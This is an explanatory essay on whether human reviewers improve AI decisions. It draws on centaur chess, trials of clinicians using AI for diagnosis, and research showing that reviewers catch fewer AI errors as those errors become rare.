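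Jon Edwards, who won the previous championship, the 32nd, had expected the change. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards had two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

Until a few years earlier, Edwards could beat opponents by doing more research than they did. In one game, a published opening guide and the engines of the time favoured castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame that the other side could hold. Edwards looked further ahead than the engines and found a rook move that led to a winning endgame. Engines based on neural networks have made such discoveries much rarer. Edwards thought the main hope left for humans was to manoeuvre for a very long time in a position with fixed pawns, where a plan can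 take more moves than an engine looks ahead.

Edwards tried this in the world final against Sergey Osipov. He planned to lure one of Osipov's pawns down the board, double his own rooks on the other side and break through. He spent dozens of moves getting the pawn part of the way. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50 such moves. He had to try something else, and the game was drawn.

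No engine played alone in the 33rd final, so nobody knows how one would have scored, and the result doesn't prove that the humans had become useless. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, as many players believe, all 17 skilled humans could have improved their engines' play slightly without any of them winning a game. The final does suggest that none of them did much harm, since a player who often replaced good moves with bad ones would have lost. The evidence fits a human contribution close to zero, whether positive or negative, despite almost three years of work.

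### Useful moves that nobody could find

A partner who is weaker overall may still sometimes find the better move. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested how often a team can benefit from this, using programs for both partners. Maia, a neural network trained to imitate human players, stood in for a strong amateur. Its partner was Leela, an engine that learned only by playing itself. When the two recommended different moves, a "manager" chose between them. The teams played 1,000 games against Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

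In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were almost equally strong. These were the average scores per game:

| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Both, with a stronger engine as manager | 0.501 at best |
| Both, with a manager trained on game results | 0.5435 |
| Both, with an "oracle" as manager | 0.799 |

The team could therefore do much better than either partner. The stronger engine was not the best manager, although it would have scored 0.942 if it had played the games itself. It evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game, but Maia and Leela had to continue from there. The trained manager had learned from earlier games which partner to trust in which positions, and it chose between them without seeing the moves they recommended. The oracle used the opponent's own program to simulate how the game would continue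 after each recommendation, which no real player could do.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired Maia with stronger versions of Leela. The engine and the trained manager each still got a better result than Leela alone at the smallest gap in strength, but neither did at the two wider gaps. The oracle still found useful moves from Maia at those wider gaps but chose them sparingly, which suggests that a few important positions accounted for most of the benefit.

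A weak reviewer may thus still have valuable knowledge long after people can no longer tell when to listen to them. But the simulation leaves out much of what human centaurs did. Maia did not prepare openings for a particular opponent, compare several engines or tell an engine to look deeper, so the human contribution may have lasted longer in real chess than in the simulation.

### No match settles the date

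None of these contests shows that human partners became a liability, let alone when. The right test would be a long match between an engine alone and a centaur with the same engine, hardware and thinking time. The 2014 and 2017 tournaments mixed engines, computers and players of different strength, and Naroditsky played with an outdated engine.

Draws also make such a test long. At the draw rate of 2017, detecting an advantage of one percentage point (a score of 51 percent) with reasonable confidence would take about 1,100 games. Two engines could easily play that many, but it would be gruelling for a human who spends two or three hours on each game. The result would also depend on the time limit, since a human who can only add noise in a one-minute game might still help with a day for each move.

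### Gwern and Cowen on the lesson of chess

The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess in his 2013 book *Average Is Over* as a model for how people might work with computers. The essayist Gwern later called this "very irresponsible" because it encouraged complacency. His comment, which avturchin (2018) reposted in *Gwern about centaurs*, argued that engines would obviously keep improving until the human became a net liability. He estimated that the era of human-computer teams, or "centaurs", lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go.

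Cowen had warned of this himself. In 2013, in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?*, he wrote that freestyle chess might be close to the point where even the most talented humans add nothing or do harm. He expected the same in other fields, and imagined someone who improves a computer's reading of medical scans for thirteen years, until the help no longer improves the results. He also explained why the human contribution might fade gradually. A human can add value by noticing where engines disagree and making them search deeper, but as engines approach perfection, it becomes harder to find serious disagreements and to judge which engine to trust.

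The two therefore agreed about where chess was heading, but disagreed about whether a partnership that might last a decade or so was a reassuring model for human work. A commenter on avturchin's post objected that a game with limited options and complete information is a poor guide to the rest of human life. Gwern replied that, in that case, Cowen and Kasparov should not have generalised from chess when it supported a conclusion they liked.

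That reply is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but it does not answer the objection. In chess, the human and the engine have the same information about the position, whereas a doctor may know something about a patient that the software was never given. Even in chess, some of the humans' most durable advantages came from knowing things that weren't on the board, such as an opponent's habits or a particular engine's weaknesses. Chess also has clear results, which make it easy to improve an engine and to notice when the human stops helping. Both would take longer in much other work.

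The worst a chess move can do is lose one game, so a human who lowers the average score can't make up for it by preventing a rare disaster. The history of human-engine teams is good evidence that a skilled partner's contribution to average performance can shrink almost to nothing within about ten years. But it doesn't show whether the same would happen to reviewers whose job is to stop one ruinous action in a million.

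People still play chess against each other even though engines are stronger. Ordinary tournaments forbid engines, and online sites use software to detect players who consult them. People accept weaker play because the contest is meant to show which person plays better. A patient waiting for a diagnosis has no such reason to prefer a less accurate human.

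## Medicine: clinicians using AI compared with AI alone

Unlike a chess player, a doctor often knows things that the software does not, so a doctor's veto might stay useful even after the software reads images better than the doctor does. To measure how much this extra knowledge helps, Agarwal and colleagues varied what their 227 radiologists knew about each patient.

### The chest X-ray experiment

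The radiologists always saw the patient's chest X-ray. Depending on the patient, they also saw the AI's predictions, the clinical history, both or neither. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gave a probability for each of several conditions based only on the image. The clinical history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can change what an image means. For example, a white patch on the lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one.

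Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai. The radiologists read all 324 cases with the patients' clinical histories, and a condition counted as present if they put its probability above 50 percent on average. The AI did not have the histories, which if anything counted against it.

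Some of the radiologists read the same X-rays both with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how its predictions affected their judgments. Thirty-three in Vietnam read X-rays from 60 patients four times, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier predictions. Another 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The other 159 saw each patient only once.

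The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The researchers scored how well each reader separated patients with a condition from patients without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, which beat 78 percent of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction scored 0.88, which beat 86 percent, so the radiologists' readings added useful information.

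Seeing the clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates about 4 percent closer to the panel's verdict on average. Seeing the AI's predictions did not bring them closer to the verdict on average, although it moved them 18 percent closer to the AI's own estimates. The predictions helped when the AI was almost sure that a condition was absent. They made the radiologists less accurate when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist had already been confident that the condition was absent.

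### How more information made some readings worse

Extra information can't make a perfect reasoner's decisions worse on average, because such a reasoner would change a decision only when the information gave them good reason to. The radiologists' losses must therefore come from mistakes in how they combined the AI's prediction with their own reading.

Agarwal and colleagues describe these mistakes in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

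log(odds with AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds without AI).

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times likelier its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if the patient did not. A perfect reasoner would give the AI's evidence and their own reading a weight of 1 each, and would judge the strength of the AI's evidence in light of what they had already seen in the image. In the version of the model that best fits the radiologists, the AI's evidence has a weight of 0.26 and their own reading has a weight of 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own reading, which is called automation neglect.

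Automation neglect alone would only have wasted some of the AI's help. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 20 percent and the AI's prediction should raise it to 60 percent. If the radiologist gives the prediction too little weight, the estimate might rise only to 35 percent. That may be too low to lead to treatment, but it is still better than 20 percent.

The harm came instead from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a condition and that a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30 percent. The AI also gives 30 percent, because of the same shadow. Its prediction adds no new information, so the probability should stay at 30 percent. But taken by itself, a prediction of 30 percent raises the odds almost fourfold compared with the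 average patient's. A radiologist who multiplies their own odds by that factor arrives at 62 percent. If they give the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, they arrive at 38 percent, which is still too high.

The same mistake can move an estimate in the wrong direction. If the radiologist had put the probability at 60 percent, and the AI usually gives about 60 percent when such patients have the condition, an AI prediction of 30 percent is a reason to lower the estimate. The radiologist raises it instead, because 30 percent is more than the usual 10 percent. Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists' estimates went up on average, while a perfect reasoner's would have gone down.

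The researchers sorted the readings by how this mistake would affect them. Error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, coded as 0 or 1.

| Effect of treating the AI's prediction as independent | Share of readings | Change in average error when the radiologist saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
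| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero, which is why the AI made no difference on average. The researchers had not registered this model before the experiment, so their explanation is less certain than the average result.

### Dividing the cases

The radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment so poorly that the best arrangement rarely shows them the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues used their formula for the two costs of review to work out who should decide each case. They set the cost of a reading at $10 and inferred from the radiologists' choices that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

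When diagnosing cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should handle more cases, up to 51 percent, and read most of those without the AI. Radiologists who handle every case alone cause losses equal to 12.4 missed diagnoses per 100 cases. The most accurate division of cases between radiologists and the AI causes smaller losses and saves $4.90 per patient, because the AI decides about half of the cases by itself. If a missed diagnosis costs $10,000, even radiologists who reasoned perfectly and saw the AI's prediction in the cases they handled should leave 21 percent of cases to the AI, because they would reach the same decision as the AI.

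These results count against both letting radiologists overrule every prediction and removing radiologists altogether, since the radiologists were more accurate than this AI when its predictions were uncertain. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a better AI would probably leave fewer such cases. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read their share of the cases as they did in the experiment, but they might read them differently if they knew the AI had handled the easy ones.

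In the experiment, 48 percent of the radiologists did better with the AI. That figure alone is little evidence of an effect, because about half would seem to improve by chance even if the AI affected nobody. Yu and colleagues examined 140 radiologists from the same project more closely in a 2024 paper in *Nature Medicine*. The AI helped some and hurt others, according to Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?*, and Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, concluded that hospitals should tailor AI help to the individual.

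A hospital would find it hard to give the AI only to the radiologists it helps, because neither a radiologist's experience nor their accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would gain. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy well gained more. The hospital would probably have to test each radiologist with and without the AI, on enough cases to tell a real gain from luck.

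### Language models and written cases

A doctor can describe a whole case to a large language model and then question its answer, which might make it easier to use well than a system that gives only a probability. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. All of them could use ordinary references, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. Graders who did not know where an answer came from awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

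The median score was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for physicians without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. It may have outscored the physicians who used it partly because the researchers had refined their prompts over several rounds, while the physicians had to work out their own.

A later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), used the same cases and scoring to test whether a better design would narrow the gap. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to assess each case itself, list where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician, and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy clinicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, the clinicians wrote down their answers before seeing the AI's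 and could then revise them.

| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first (means) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, clinician first (means) | 75% | 82% | 87% |

Clinicians in the later trial scored clearly better with the AI than without it, but their scores could not be distinguished from those of the AI alone. The score for the AI alone comes from only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a real gap of several points. The clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion also got a second look at every case, which may account for some of their gain. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's opinion.

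The AI's answers also depended on whether the clinician answered first. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had already seen the clinician's answer, but only 3 percent of the time when it went first. The AI was sometimes swayed even though it had been instructed to disregard the clinician's view. A doctor who treats such agreement as independent confirmation counts their own opinion twice, as the radiologists did with one shadow.

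In a second trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Goh and colleagues tested 92 physicians on decisions about patient care, such as which treatment to start. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Doctors who work with language models therefore do not always trail the model by as much as they did in the 2023 experiment. That gap shrank to between two and five points when the researchers improved the design, although the underlying model was still a version of GPT-4.

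Stronger models may widen the gap again. In *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues reported testing o1-preview, a later OpenAI model that works through problems in steps, on 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. The model worked from the unedited text of health records at arrival, at first contact with a physician, and at admission to a ward. Two doctors graded its opinions and those of attending physicians without knowing which were which. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) reports that the model matched or beat the physicians at every point and had its largest lead on arrival, when the least information is available. So language models' strength in diagnosis extends beyond tidy written cases. But the study compared the model with physicians, so it can't show whether a physician who reviewed the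 model's opinions would have improved them.

Clinicians who benefit from accurate AI suggestions may still fail to catch wrong ones. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues. They gave 44 physicians a 20-hour course on AI and then six written cases. Half of the physicians could consult accurate AI suggestions throughout. For the other half, three of the suggestions contained planted errors. In one case, the patient's blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, but the AI suggested the nerve disease ALS and cited a test result that the physicians never received. The physicians with flawed suggestions scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others.

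In a 2023 American study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI predictions lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided level. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to help. These clinicians relied too much on a bad AI, whereas the radiologists relied too little on a fairly good one. The same reviewer can make both mistakes, because both come from not knowing when the AI is right. Such a reviewer would have a low catch rate and a high false override rate.

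### Breast cancer screening

The best evidence that AI can help clinicians comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) compared radiologists who used AI with the usual arrangement, in which two radiologists read each scan without it. The AI rated how suspicious each scan was, and most scans then needed only one reader. Radiologists with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for the usual pairs, and raised no more false alarms. In interim results, AI had also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

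The trial followed real patients long enough to count the cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 12 percent fewer of these cancers with AI, although the difference could be due to chance. The result is a good reason to give radiologists this AI.

The trial did not test whether radiologists are still needed alongside the AI, because no group had its scans read by the AI alone. The radiologists may have found cancers that the AI missed and dismissed many of its false alarms. They may also have overruled it when it was right. The trial therefore gives screening programmes no evidence for either removing or keeping the remaining reader.

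### The argument for AI alone

In August 2026, an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* argued that physicians who supervise AI may soon make care worse. It was written by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs the online clinic Curai Health. Vinod Khosla has investments in both Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

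In the essay, Emanuel and his co-authors claim that AI alone already does better than physicians alone at five kinds of mental work: taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They also claim that once AI alone is better than humans alone, adding a human lowers its performance. If both claims are true, patients will get the best care on these tasks from AI alone. They expect AI to be ready to work without physicians on some such tasks, and maybe many, by 2030.

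Some of their evidence for the superiority of AI looks overwhelming:

| Measure | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the patient's complaints, share rated favourably | 97% | 50% |
| Prescribing appropriate treatment | 90% | 37% |
| Ranking the correct diagnosis first in complex cases | 60% | 15.9% |
| Median days to reach the right insulin dose | 15 | more than 56 |

The top two rows come from 159 simulated consultations with Google's system AMIE. In the diagnosis study, OpenAI's model o3 worked on 377 cases, while 20 internists saw only 302 of them. The insulin figures come from a 2023 trial with real diabetes patients, but only 16 in each group. In 56 difficult cases, Microsoft's diagnostic system also reached the right answer about four times as often as physicians. But the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the comparison exaggerates the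 difference patients would see.

Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where they think people and AI still work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians (summarized in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?*, 2026). The chest X-ray experiment only partly supports this view, because its AI beat most of the radiologists and the best way to use both was to have them work separately.

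The evidence that physicians lower the performance of a better AI is weaker than the essay suggests. The essay relies mainly on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers many tasks outside medicine. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. But a team that does not outperform the AI may still match it, as the clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial may have done. The essay's comparison with chess has a similar weakness, because human-engine teams and engines alone were still nearly level in 2017.

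The most striking clinical evidence for the essay's argument is that GPT-4 scored 92 percent, while physicians who used it scored 76 percent. epocrates notes that Emanuel and his co-authors set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Newer models are stronger, so this is reasonable when judging how good AI has become. But for the same reason, the 2023 experiment with GPT-4 is a poor guide to how physicians work with current models.

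Emanuel attributes the harm to a better AI leaving physicians fewer errors to correct, which is also what the break-even formula implies. In an interview with Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, he gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time. A physician who catches half of that AI's errors makes the results worse unless they wrongly change fewer than about one in 2,000 of its correct answers. But o3 put the right diagnosis first in only 60 percent of complex cases, which leaves physicians plenty of errors to correct. Their review then helps only if they can tell which diagnoses are wrong.

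The essay attributes physicians' poor judgment of AI to distrust of algorithms, which appears in about 75 percent of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. It adds that physicians who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it. Distrust is consistent with the radiologists' automation neglect, but it can't explain why clinicians in Pakistan and the United States followed bad AI advice.

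### Replies from physicians

Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in medicine, agrees that AI will often beat doctors when someone gives it a well-chosen set of facts, and that doctors may then hinder it. But he questions whether AI can get those facts from patients, who often don't know which of their symptoms matter. He cites an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described a case to it than when it received the written case.

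Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They pointed out that the laypeople in the Oxford study were describing someone else's illness. One of them turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a bad headache, a mistake the patient would be unlikely to make. They also cited Zeltzer and colleagues' study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. The physicians who then saw the patients had access to the AI's recommendations but made worse ones themselves.

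The headache example is a fair criticism of the Oxford study, although real patients also leave things out. The 461 visits are some of the best evidence for Emanuel's view, because the AI collected the facts itself and the patients were real. They don't prove that reviewing the AI's advice makes a physician's decisions worse than the advice, because a physician with access to a recommendation may never read it. The visits also involved only problems that an online clinic can handle.

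Others think AI depends on human work that the studies don't account for. A commenter on a reply by the oncologist Vinay Prasad argued that in every study where a model beat physicians, a human expert had first assembled and checked the case. The commenter cited a study by Hager and colleagues of 2,400 real patients, in which the models did far worse when they had to gather the information themselves. "Every study" is too strong, given the 461 visits and the emergency cases in Boston. But even in Boston, the model read notes that clinicians had written after examining the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers there, told Narang that models are good at questioning a patient and at using facts a physician has collected, but not at the rest of the process, such as examining the patient or calling other people for more information.

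For now, a physician may therefore be more useful as a source of facts for the AI than as a reviewer of its conclusions. The physician would examine the patient, notice when the patient hesitates over an answer, and check doubtful entries in the record, and the AI would reason from those findings. The physician would not need a veto over the diagnosis to do this.

Better diagnoses may also fail to make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji points out that past attempts to improve hospitals often improved a measurable step without improving outcomes. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, in which AI improved how clinicians recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the number of treatments that failed. That AI was advising clinicians, so the result is also a reason for caution about using AI as an assistant. The cardiologist Eric Topol similarly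 objected that none of the essay's studies took place in real-world medicine, and called its argument unproven. Emanuel told Southwick that there were few studies in real clinical settings and blamed this on the lack of rules for approving AI, paying for it and assigning liability.

The American College of Physicians takes the opposite position to the essay, saying that AI should "complement and not supplant the logic and decision making of physicians" (quoted in Medical Economics). The American Medical Association (AMA) agrees that AI should have a supportive role, according to Advisory Board (2026). The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Many people would not, but chest pain is a hard case for AI alone because the patient may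 need a physical examination and a procedure within minutes. Someone who needs their blood pressure medicine adjusted might accept treatment by AI alone.

Wachter's other objection concerns what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatment. He compares them to a hotel doorman whose other duties the hotel may discover only after replacing him with an automatic door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. That leaves much room for improvement, but the figure doesn't show how many of those errors an AI would avoid or what new ones it would make. Prasad takes a middle view. He writes that patients will still need comfort, but that an oncologist may spend only a small part of the week giving it, and a nurse could often do it as well.

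In *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two physicians who helped run the 2023 GPT-4 trial, accept that AI increasingly matches or beats doctors at diagnosis. They argue that a clinician must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the result, however accurate AI becomes (UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026)). Their argument is a reason to keep a physician in charge of treatment, but it doesn't require the physician to check every diagnosis. For example, an AI could diagnose a slow-growing cancer by itself, and a physician could then help the patient decide whether surgery is worth the risk.

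## Why reviewers find less as AI errors become rare

The break-even example assumed a reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors, however rare they are. Real reviewers probably catch a smaller share as the AI improves, for three reasons that need different remedies. People overlook rare things even when they are trying to find them. They also gain less from careful checking when the AI is nearly always right. And a better AI may produce so much more work that nobody has time to check it properly.

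### Overlooking rare targets

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more breast cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal work of a hospital's screening service. They added them slowly enough that only about 1 percent of all scans showed cancer, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted scan. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 scans in one session, so half of the scans they saw showed cancer.

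The radiologists missed 15 of the cancers, or 30 percent, in their normal work but 12 percent of the same cancers in the session. In the session, all six readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the missed cancers were visible.

The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, because the radiologists knew the session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, try harder with real patients. That is plausible, but people may also be more careful when they know researchers are scoring them.

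Laboratory experiments also show this effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons between searches with rare targets and searches in which about half of the trials had a target. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a change in "criterion", in signal detection theory), but they were about as good at telling targets from everything else (their "sensitivity"). The average shift in criterion was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, though this is probably an overestimate because small studies tended to find the largest shifts. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices.

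This reluctance is sensible when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but dangerous when a miss does far more harm, as with cancer.

Reluctance may not fully explain the hospital result. The radiologists raised false alarms on 20 percent of the healthy scans in their normal work and 27 percent in the session. If greater reluctance were the only cause of that difference, they would have missed about 17 percent of cancers in normal work, instead of the 30 percent they did miss. However, with only 50 healthy scans, the false-alarm rates are too uncertain to show whether something else contributed.

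The frequency of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An AI that makes many kinds of mistake, each of them rare, could therefore be hard to check even if its mistakes are fairly common overall.

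Some misses in laboratory searches are probably hasty answers. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed few rare targets when they could correct their responses. Haste is less likely to explain the misses of a radiologist who can look at a scan for as long as necessary.

Adding more reviewers doesn't always help, because they may all share the same reluctance to flag errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51 percent of the cancerous ones. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies a mistake that most people make. Letting any one reviewer stop an output would catch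 more errors but also stop more correct outputs.

### Checking an AI that seems reliable

Experiments on people who check AI output rarely use rare errors, but they do show how a good reputation can protect a bad AI.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI helping them was 96 percent accurate, but it was right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

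The participants' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent between the first ten recordings and the last ten. They did worse than the AI at the start, when it was good, and still followed it 42 percent of the time at the end, when it was always wrong. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer. Their first answers did not get measurably worse over the experiment, but their confidence in those answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. On the last ten recordings, their final answers were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the participants who saw the AI's answer first. People who expect the AI to be accurate may take a disagreement with it as a sign that they are wrong.

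Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI, followed by 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians in an experiment by Biro and colleagues caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

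In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed mistakes that made the code visibly fail but often missed those that didn't, and were confident in the code anyway. In earlier interviews, one regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Visible failures are also the easiest for an AI to find and fix by itself, so as AI improves, the remaining mistakes may be mostly the kind that people miss.

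People do not necessarily defer completely to a good AI. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but by less than the improvement justified.

### When careful checking doesn't pay

Even a reviewer who never loses concentration has reason to check less as the AI improves. The worker in Lijo's model, who checks an AI's drafts for defects, chooses how long to spend on each one. With the same costs as before, the best choice depends on the AI's error rate:

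| AI's error rate | Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Drafts with a missed defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 10 to 1 percent, this worker saves time but lets through just as many defects. The falling catch rate is reasonable here, because more checking would take more time than it saved. It becomes a failure if the worker trusts the AI too much. A worker who believes the error rate is 1 percent when it is 10 percent will check for less than a minute and let through ten times as many defects.

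Many reviewers have even less reason to check, because someone else pays for the errors they miss. Suppose that checking a case costs the reviewer k in time and effort, and that the employer can't see whether the reviewer checked. The employer pays a bonus b whenever the final result is correct. If the reviewer makes no false overrides, checking raises the chance of a correct result by e × c, the AI's error rate times the catch rate. Checking is therefore worthwhile for the reviewer only if

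b ≥ k / (e × c).

If k is $1 and c is 80 percent, the bonus has to be at least $12.50 when the AI errs in 10 percent of cases, $125 when it errs in 1 percent, and $1,250 when it errs in 0.1 percent.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. The firm has to pay the bonus in nearly every case, because the AI is nearly always right whether or not anyone checks. Suppose an uncorrected error costs the firm $100,000 and the AI errs in 0.1 percent of cases. Checking then saves the firm $80 per case and costs the reviewer $1 in effort, but the bonus would cost the firm about $1,250 per case. A fine of $1,250 for each missed error would give the reviewer the same incentive and would rarely be charged, but few employees would agree to it.

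Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If a firm pays a fixed amount for each correct result, the payment must grow in proportion to 1/e, even if the firm checks only a random sample of results. More elaborate accuracy-based payments may grow more slowly, but they still grow without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

A firm that won't pay this much can let the AI work alone and accept some failures. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, the firm can also delay using the AI, or choose a less reliable one that keeps reviewers engaged. Or it can pay the reviewer an ordinary wage with no reward for checking, but the reviewer will then probably check in name only.

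A firm may prefer a less reliable AI because it can save more on reviewer bonuses than it loses to the extra errors. Suppose an uncorrected error costs $1,000. With an AI that errs in 10 percent of cases, the firm pays about $12 per case in bonuses and loses $20 to errors the reviewer misses, for a total of $32. With an AI that errs in 4 percent of cases, it pays $31 in bonuses and loses $8 to missed errors, for a total of $39, or loses $40 if it drops review. This preference won't last if AI keeps improving, because an AI that errs in 1 percent of cases costs the firm only $10 per case without a reviewer.

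An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gives some support to the idea that reviewers find less when AI errors are rare. He asked 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications. According to Ethan Mollick's account, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. The account doesn't show whether the recruiters stopped paying attention or decided that careful work was not worth the effort.

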